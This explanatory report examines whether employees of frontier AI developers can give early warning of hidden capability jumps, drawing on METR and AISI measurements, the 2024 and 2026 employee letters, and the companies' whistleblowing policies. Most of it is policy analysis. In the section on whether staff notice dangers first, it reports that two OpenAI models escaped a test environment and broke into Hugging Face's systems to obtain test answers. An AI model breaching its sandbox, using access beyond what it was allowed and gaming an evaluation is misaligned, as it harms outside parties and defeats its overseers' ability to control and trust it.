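# Employee whistleblowing as early warning of capability jumps inside AI developers

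## What staff can see first and how a warning travels

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by a current or former worker, of danger or wrongdoing in an organisation to someone who could act on it, inside or outside. It became a public issue in the AI industry in 2024, when 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of the systems they were building. Much of the debate since then has concerned frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (Statutes define the group by training compute and revenue.)

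AI developers use new models for their own coding and research for weeks or months before customers can buy them. This internal use can also continue after a release or happen without one. A capability jump is a large rise, over weeks or months, in what a developer's best model can do, whether or not the company releases it. Some jumps are public. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) cite late 2024, when OpenAI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 1% to 25% in a month. When a jump happens during internal use, staff know first, and they may be the only people who know until the company decides to disclose it. This is the basis for the idea that they could give early warning.

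Outsiders have a stake in how AI companies use their models internally, even if every product on sale is safe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company using its best model to speed up AI research is already deciding what later public models will be able to do and when they will arrive, and that nobody outside the company can examine those decisions.

### Signs of a jump, and who sees them

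The earliest sign of a capability jump would be a model doing better during training than forecast. Engineers plot the model's error, or its score on practice tasks, against the computing power used so far, and compare the plot with a forecast from smaller runs. This comparison can give them a hint of a jump before anyone has used the model.

Test results follow. Anthropic gives each new version of Claude, its family of models, the same piece of code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averages roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world training speed-up; the comparison between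 models is the informative part.)

Other signs appear in employees' daily work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Employees can notice changes in their own work without access to a training dashboard. One remarked that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself".

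Outsiders learned these figures because Anthropic chose to publish them. The company's charts also mark "internal access" to Mythos Preview as a separate stage before release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, was a much less complete disclosure. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, whose training had ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, cites METR's appendix as giving the newest of them a score of 178.6 on Anthropic's composite index of benchmark results. The best public model in that comparison, Claude Opus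 5.5, scored 174.5.

The hidden models added only four points, but they changed the reading of the whole trend. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still have argued for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Since even specialists in measuring AI progress could misjudge it until they had inside access, a ministry or a newspaper has little chance of judging it correctly from outside.

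Watching for new model names would not be enough either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a later version of Mythos Preview that had kept the same name. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that no model had completed before. AISI concludes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that notable jumps do not always require a new release.

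Job roles give a fair idea of who would meet which sign.

| Sign | Who would meet it first | What outsiders have during internal use |
|---|---|---|
| A training run beats its forecast | Training staff | Nothing |
| Scores leap on internal tests | Evaluation and safety staff; contractors who write or grade the tests | Nothing, unless the company shares results with an evaluator |
| The model takes over research or engineering tasks | Anyone working beside it, including product staff | Figures the company chooses to publish later |
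| Spending on AI agents climbs steeply | Infrastructure and finance staff | Guesses from the company's total computing capacity |
| The model gets past its technical limits | Security staff | Reports from victims, if there are any |

The right-hand column has few entries because companies face few requirements to disclose this information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, acknowledges throughout that outsiders know little about current practice. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) still found limited outside oversight and little guidance on what companies should reveal. They proposed that companies disclose information on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

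The middle column can also shrink, because companies restrict access to sensitive projects to protect them from rivals and spies. OpenAI treats the internal designs of its models as one of its closest secrets, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal text in Hindustan Times. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR's evaluators, but excludes categories such as model architectures. Even for the November assessment, METR interviewed only about 15 key staff, and the interviews left out the most sensitive topics. METR believed that the two researchers it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up. So only a handful of people may know the full picture, while hundreds of others know part of it. Each restriction leaves fewer potential witnesses and makes them easier to identify,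 since fewer people could have been the source of a disclosure.

### What counts as whistleblowing

To meet the definition, a disclosure must concern danger or wrongdoing and go to someone who could act on it. These two tests distinguish several things that people tend to group together.

An internal complaint about pay or a bad manager is not whistleblowing, because its content does not qualify. A complaint to the head of research that a model has outgrown its safeguards passes both tests, so it is whistleblowing even if it stays inside the company. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, most often to the press. Giving a reporter evidence of danger can be both a leak and whistleblowing, however the law treats it, but leaking a launch date is only a leak. A public resignation may show that someone is worried, but it does not alert anyone to a particular event unless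 the person describes what they saw. Open letters tend to argue for a policy. The 2024 letter, for example, called for protection for people who raise concerns and did not report anything a particular model had done.

### Who could receive a warning

Wilson and colleagues sort the recipients of a warning into three levels: the employer, government, and everyone else, which mostly means the press. At the employer, managers can halt a project quickly, and the board can overrule them. Government recipients include federal agencies, the state attorney general, who enforces state law, and Congress, which can hold hearings and demand documents. The press cannot force anyone to act, but its coverage can make a problem hard to ignore.

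Outside evaluators don't fit this scheme well. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and internal tools at Anthropic since October 2026. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. An Anthropic engineer could now take a warning to someone in the same office who is not a colleague, understands the evidence and has a right to publish. This new kind of recipient is probably a good one for technical warnings, though METR cannot order anybody to stop. Its publishing rights also depend on the agreement. The November assessment ran under separate terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*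 (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

Warnings seldom go straight to the recipient with the most power. A journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that people usually start by raising the concern informally, generally more than once. Almost all of them then try an official channel, and they approach reporters or legislators only when that has failed. It can be awkward for a warning to stop at the official channel. OpenAI's runs through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

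### Five steps, two clocks

For a disclosure to work as an early warning, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone notices a change.
2. That person interprets it correctly, as a jump and not a good week or a flattering test.
3. They decide to speak.
4. The warning reaches a recipient who can act.
5. The recipient acts in time.

A warning is lost if any one of the five steps fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds four times in five. One witness then produces a useful warning about one time in three (0.8 multiplied by itself five times is 0.33). With three independent witnesses and a shared recipient, the chance rises to about 57%. Restricted projects are a worry because they have fewer witnesses. But assuming independence overstates the benefit of extra witnesses, since colleagues read the same dashboards and fear the same employer.

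Staff can misinterpret what they see even when they have all the figures. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that capabilities were progressing at about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Both figures can be right because they measure different things, but an engineer who felt twelve times as productive and assumed the whole company had sped up as much would give a badly exaggerated warning. Surveys do not resolve this difficulty. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on a survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, evidence that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists as non-public. METR (2026), reviewing that report in May, thought the survey gave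 little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

Anthropic seems to have wavered on how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. An employee who had seen both versions could have reported the discrepancy, but it was a difference in confidence, which is hard to raise an alarm about.

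Timing needs two more terms. Reporting delay is the time between an event inside a company and its disclosure by staff. Lead time is the time between a warning reaching someone who can act and the harm it warns of. If T is the interval from the jump to the harm and D is the reporting delay, the lead time L is what remains:

L = T − D

The warning is useful only if L is longer than the time the recipient needs to respond. Complaining to a deskmate does not stop the first clock, because the deskmate cannot act on the warning. A manager who delays passing the warning on leaves the next recipient with less lead time.

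How much delay is too much depends on how fast the models change. The usual measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete on its own. Anthropic estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months, down from an earlier seven. AISI gets 4.2 months for software tasks, or 4 if it includes Mythos Preview. Both estimates rest on METR's measurements, so they don't independently confirm each other, but AISI's separate set of cyber tasks gave 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models beat that trend. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power D/4 during a delay of D months. After two months the best model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the model in the warning could; after a year, eight times as long. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is not a forecast, and these test sets contain few of the longest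 tasks. Still, a delay that would be tolerable in an industry whose products change every decade could leave an AI disclosure out of date.

### A test case

An engineer at a frontier AI developer works with an unreleased model that the company uses internally. Within two months, the model goes from assisting with AI research to doing most of it. It picks the experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and interprets the results, while staff mainly approve its work. No law has been broken, nobody has been harmed, and the company has told no one outside about the change.

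The starting point is close to where at least one real company stands. In October 2026 METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Two months is a short time for the rest of the change. On trend, the length of the tasks the model can complete would grow by only about 40% in that time, or half a doubling. But a modest gain can sharply change the division of labour if checking the model's work comes to take less effort than doing the work oneself.

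The engineer has less evidence of wrongdoing than the whistleblowers people usually imagine. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its employees consider easy to get around and misrepresents the test results in public. Even then, they think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The test case involves no false statement, failed test or release, only a change in who does the research. The engineer also cannot work out how long it is safe to wait, because nobody knows T when no harm is yet in sight.

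## The case for insiders as an early warning

The case for staff as a natural early warning usually starts with the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its 13 signers included four current and seven former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. Six signers withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees, so Nanda was the only named signer who listed a current job at one of the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed by name, had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

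In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. At the time, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signers did not trust every company to volunteer it. Without effective government oversight, they argued, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

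They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish critics by interfering with vested equity or other benefits they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
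3. It will support open criticism, and let staff take concerns about risk to the public as well as to those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The commitment on confidential information goes furthest. It would leave employees free to go to the public unless their company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and an independent body, in which case they must try that first. Either way, they should not release confidential details unnecessarily.

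Suppose the engineer in the test case works at a company that has only an internal hotline. The hotline doesn't reach regulators or outside experts, so under the signers' terms the engineer could go straight to a newspaper with the news that an unreleased model now does most of the research. If the company had a channel that also reached regulators and outside experts, the engineer would have to use it and wait. Companies that wanted to keep their secrets would therefore have a strong reason to build one.

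The signers did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long silence must last before it counts as failure. Both gaps could delay an early warning. A company could spend six months considering a complaint and maintain that its process had not yet failed. If the four-month doubling trend held, the length of tasks that models can complete would nearly triple in that time.

### What the companies did

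An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters the same day that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its new Safety and Security Committee. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) lists the committee's members as chief executive Sam Altman, three board members and five engineering executives, so a complaint that reached it would go partly to the people who ran the projects. Google and Anthropic did not return requests for comment from the New York Post (2024).

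OpenAI has made some progress on three of the commitments. It had already promised in May 2024 not to enforce its non-disparagement terms. Wilson and colleagues credit the letter with the removal of these terms, but the order of events suggests that press coverage had more to do with it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* traces the change to reporting by Vox the month before the letter.

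On channels and open criticism, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to speak up about AI safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. OpenAI says the policy "expressly prohibits harassment and retaliation" against people who raise issues. Wilson and colleagues were unconvinced by the company's position in 2025. OpenAI had said that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement, but they thought this might fall short of a promise not to punish employees for making them, and the statement did not appear to cover Congress. They also doubted that many employees knew of the company's intentions or trusted them. No company seems to have accepted the commitment on publishing confidential information.

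The letter had more success in Washington, where it helped prompt bills in Congress. One of the signers, William Saunders, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 at a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

### The argument, premise by premise

Later supporters have turned the letter's complaint into an argument for legally protecting staff who speak up. They argue that staff learn of a danger before anyone else, while their employers have reasons to keep quiet about it and governments have few other ways of finding out. Legal protection would therefore help obtain warnings that nobody else could give, and they say it would place little burden on companies.

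The claim that staff know first has the best evidence, at least for capability jumps during internal use. Bullock and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, add that often only the people who helped build a model can recognise its risks. Wilson and colleagues write that whistleblowing speeds up detection and correction more than external monitoring does, but their source is a 2019 article on private accountability, which doesn't settle whether this holds for today's developers.

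However, staff do not always notice a danger first, since having access to a model does not mean anyone is watching for problems. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

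There is also good evidence that companies have motives for silence. The 2024 signers spoke of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and employees have since described the pressure from inside. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote in 2026 that competition seemed to push all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. But companies with such motives don't always stay silent. Anthropic, for example, chose to publish its June 2026 figures on AI-written code. Supporters of relying on insiders have to assume that companies will be less open about the changes that matter most. The redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic make that plausible, but they don't show that the company hid a danger.

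The claim about government's lack of sources is now the most dated. Bullock and Arnold listed the alternatives in 2025: safety tests before release, third-party audits, registration and information-sharing rules, and reports of adverse events. They observed that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory and was unlikely to do so soon. By the summer of 2026, federal officials plainly had some information about models close to release. Nolan reports that they made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after deciding that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models.

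US officials probably knew much less about how developers used their models internally. In July 2026, Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called for more transparency about frontier training and internal deployment, arguing that democratic decisions are impossible without that information. His call suggests that officials did not already have it.

Bullock and Arnold expect whistleblowers to remain useful even if government acquires better sources. They point to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which oversees a heavily regulated industry and has still awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. That is about $5 million each, so the agency evidently finds the tips valuable. The comparison is weaker on timing, because the SEC pays for information that leads to successful enforcement, which normally means somebody has already broken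 a rule. A capability jump can happen without breaking any rule, and the total paid out doesn't show how early the tips came.

Bullock and Arnold call whistleblower protection "minimally burdensome". A company would only have to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report to the government, and would not have to file reports, follow prescribed safety practices or hold back a product. Bullock and Arnold note that even commentators wary of regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to bills of this kind. This is good evidence that likely opponents saw little to fear, though nobody has measured the burden.

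The main potential cost is the loss of trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate it, for several reasons:

- A whistleblower can often report that a test found a serious risk without revealing how the company tests or trains its models.
- If the evidence does contain secrets, it can go to officials alone. Federal trade secret law already makes room for confidential disclosures to government or to a lawyer, but not for disclosures to the press.
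- Safety rules for hazardous chemicals already require employers to make trade secrets available for accident investigations and audits.
- Few known whistleblowers have harmed a company by exposing its secrets, and in the cases that exist the secret was part of the wrongdoing.

The distinction between a finding and the method behind it works less well for capability jumps, because a finding such as how much an unreleased model speeds up research is itself valuable to rivals. Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's assessment on those grounds. Protecting whistleblowers also poses little risk to companies partly because the proposals confine disclosures to government and internal channels. Companies would have more to lose under the 2024 letter, whose signers wanted public disclosure available as a last resort.

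The argument also assumes that protection will lead people to come forward soon, which its supporters seldom examine. Bullock and Arnold reason that a ban on retaliation removes a deterrent and signals that government values whistleblowers. Direct evidence from AI companies is thin. Wilson and colleagues quote three replies from an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit then known as OAISIS/Third Opinion, but give no figures. One employee knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. A clear law could help that person a lot. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and a law is much less likely to reassure someone who fears being left out of the next project. A third thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but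 the more modest proposals don't cover that route.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative also offers help at an earlier stage through Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts, anonymously and without revealing sensitive information, whether a concern is justified. For someone who has seen only part of the evidence for a capability jump, this advice could be as valuable as legal protection.

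In a more ambitious version of the case, staff can also make the company change course. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in late 2026 that events were moving too fast to wait for governments to act. He wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He thinks companies listen partly because many people in them want to do the right thing, and partly because they are "scared their staff are going to conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent.

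Wiblin is an advocate, and it is his own judgement that such pressure has a "pretty remarkable" record. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would save time because the person receiving the warning would already work at the company. It works only if enough colleagues know what is happening to put pressure on the company by threatening to leave, and secrecy around a restricted project could prevent that.

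### A letter that employers endorsed

Two years after the first letter, a far larger group of employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

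The open letter had 1,134 signers on launch day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) recorded the count. The copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Three of the 13 people behind the 2024 letter are on it: Nanda, still at Google, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both moved to Anthropic. On the evening of launch day, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures based on LinkedIn headcounts and reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

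These numbers are weaker evidence of courage than they seem, because senior leaders signed too, and an employee who signs what the chief executive has signed is hardly defying the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic officially supported the statement. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing development, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Altman as saying similarly in a podcast interview, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

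Even so, 267 of the launch-day signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Their reasons are unknown, and some may only have wanted to avoid attention online. But if that many people wanted anonymity for a statement that revealed no secrets and had their leaders' support, many more would presumably want it for a disclosure their employer opposed.

Another letter from 2026 is a better test of whether employees will pressure their employer. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist US military demands to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The companies were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were taking a position on a pending business decision. But they were arguing about policy, not revealing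 anything that outsiders did not know.

*Pacing the Frontier* showed outsiders how many informed people were worried. Some signers also added first-hand accounts. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still found the recent pace "a shock". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Geoff Penington, who used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. None of them gave figures, but an attentive official could have taken their comments as a reason to ask for some.

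METR later estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic began about nine months before the letter. The letter came a little over three months before METR published its findings, so it was useful as a warning about the general trend, though Anthropic had officially made many of the same points in June.

Many people could sign the letter because its text was so general. The signers disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary, while Anthropic's Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, considers it about as explicit as it could have been without losing signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought it played down the danger too much.

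John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge". Employees who had worried privately could now see that hundreds of colleagues, and some of their bosses, worried too. That may make it easier for one of them to raise a concern internally. But a warning about a particular hidden model could not gather support this way, because only a few people might know the facts, and circulating a draft for signatures would spread the secret that the signers were deciding whether to disclose.

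## The case against relying on insiders

AI companies have their own reasons to stop such secrets from spreading, including safety. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and lists protection of the weights in eleven. Developers promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous, because they expect more sophisticated thieves. A capability jump would therefore give a company reason to tighten secrecy just when a warning from its staff would be most valuable.

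Designs can leak more easily than weights, because the weights are enormous files, while an employee can explain the idea behind a new model in a chat message. OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret, and forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, citing US national security. It makes an exception for disclosures that the law protects, so employees can take some secrets to a regulator but not to a newspaper.

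Companies also worry about becoming impossible to run. A Transformer article that broadly favours whistleblowing accepts that executives "rightly fear" this, and that staff might release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Staff at frontier developers often disagree about safety, and they would argue less frankly if anyone who lost an argument could publish it. In its current policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether the people behind it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

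Colleagues may also be better placed than outsiders to judge a concern. OpenAI calls evaluating safety concerns a "high context endeavor". If an engineer mistook their own productivity gain for the pace of the whole company, a colleague who knew the other measurements could correct the error in a few minutes, but a reporter probably could not.

Some evidence from other industries supports internal reporting. *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their policies, cites a 2020 study by researchers at George Washington University. The appeal comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit behind the Third Opinion service. The study analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms and found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. But this may be because well-run firms both encourage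 reports and avoid fines. The study also measured legal trouble, which a capability jump need not cause.

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, saying the protections could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which includes such protections.

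### The companies' own channels

If concerns are best raised internally, it matters a lot how developers handle them. OpenAI has published the most detail on this. Its January 2026 policy separates safety concerns from misconduct and lists "Emerging risk from new model capabilities" as one example of a safety concern. An employee could therefore report a capability jump even if nobody had broken a rule.

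If ordinary discussion fails or feels uncomfortable, OpenAI staff can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. They can exchange messages with the team anonymously through the line, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them. Compliance then consults people who know the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that reviews severe risks) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

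The policy is also less specific about timing for safety concerns than for misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended. Compliance could properly tell the engineer in the test case that research leaders know about the change and have discussed it, and the matter could end there without the board hearing of it.

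Employees may still go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The company's policy names Congress as one of these authorities, which resolves one of the doubts Wilson and colleagues raised in 2025. The policy also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside system called NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's conduct. Research partners and evaluation organisations seem able to use the channel too. Other misconduct falls under policies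 that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency system for staff to report incidents of harmful use and a forum for them to suggest safety improvements.

A capability jump does not in itself breach Anthropic's scaling policy. An engineer using the anonymous channel as intended would have to point to a commitment that Anthropic had failed to keep, which becomes harder if the company loosens its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies, urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier pledges to pause development.

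Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no public whistleblowing policy in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Meta's code does much the same and links to a reporting line, but Meta has not made public the full policy it mentions. In its 2026 index, the institute rates the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but considers it undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. xAI has said publicly that its staff have protections for raising concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety".

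Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives survey answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of which were more forthcoming there. All four said that they accepted anonymous reports and that the people handling them could investigate senior management without approval. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies covered misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities, as well as gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not select that option. xAI's policy covered only violations of law, so the engineer in the test case would have had nothing to report under it. The companies were describing their own policies, and OpenAI's answers predate its 2026 revision.

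| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymous reports | Route to the board | Public data on use or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Yes | If Compliance escalates the concern | None |
| Anthropic, for scaling-policy breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes | Unclear | No regular data; some information shared in a review with METR |
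| Google DeepMind | Channels in Google's code of conduct | Yes | Unclear | None |
| Meta | Channels in its code of conduct, including a reporting line | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| xAI | A manager, the legal department or human resources | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | Board not among the listed recipients | None |

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign, backed by more than 35 signatories, that asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also asked for figures on how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what happens as a result and how many of the people who report go on to leave. By January 2026, two of the six companies AIWI follows had published a policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not.

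The campaign may deserve some credit for Anthropic's decision, which AIWI says came without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. Its influence on OpenAI is harder to judge, because OpenAI first published a policy in October 2024, before the campaign, and told AIWI that the 2026 revision was already under way when it received AIWI's criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met. Another company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

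None of the six developers regularly publishes figures on whistleblowing outcomes. By comparison, AIWI points out that 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how many reports an AI developer's channel receives each year or whether any of them has changed a decision. They therefore have to take the companies' claim that concerns are best raised internally mostly on trust.

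### When the leadership already knows

An internal channel is least useful when the concern is about the people in charge, because a complaint made through the proper channel can still end up with them. AIWI found no separate route in OpenAI's policy for complaints about senior leaders, and no way for employees to appeal an outcome to the board's safety committee. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, one of the bodies Compliance may escalate a concern to. At Anthropic, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to another senior executive.

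The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. OpenAI's revised policy gives the central role to Compliance. AIWI considers this an improvement but still thinks it is unclear how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and executives.

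This weakness is more apparent with capability jumps than with most other dangers. Internal channels work well when managers have missed something, such as a faulty safety test or a team that hides poor results. But executives who are using a new model for the company's research already know roughly what it can do, so they would learn little from a report except that somebody was worried. AIWI advises insiders to ask how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the issue, and in the test case that is not very likely. The board might still learn something from the engineer, and the government almost certainly would.

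Reporting internally can also be risky for the employee. AIWI writes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Much of that is expected, because most people report internally first and an employer cannot easily punish an informant it doesn't know about. Even so, if an employee complains internally and then goes to a regulator, the company already knows whom to suspect.

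The companies can fairly reply that an internal channel can be useful without handling every case. A manager who takes a warning seriously can stop a project the same day, faster than any agency could. But staff may treat the channel as a required first step, and lose months there when the people who receive the warning already know the facts and have decided to carry on.

### Information that arrives without a whistleblower

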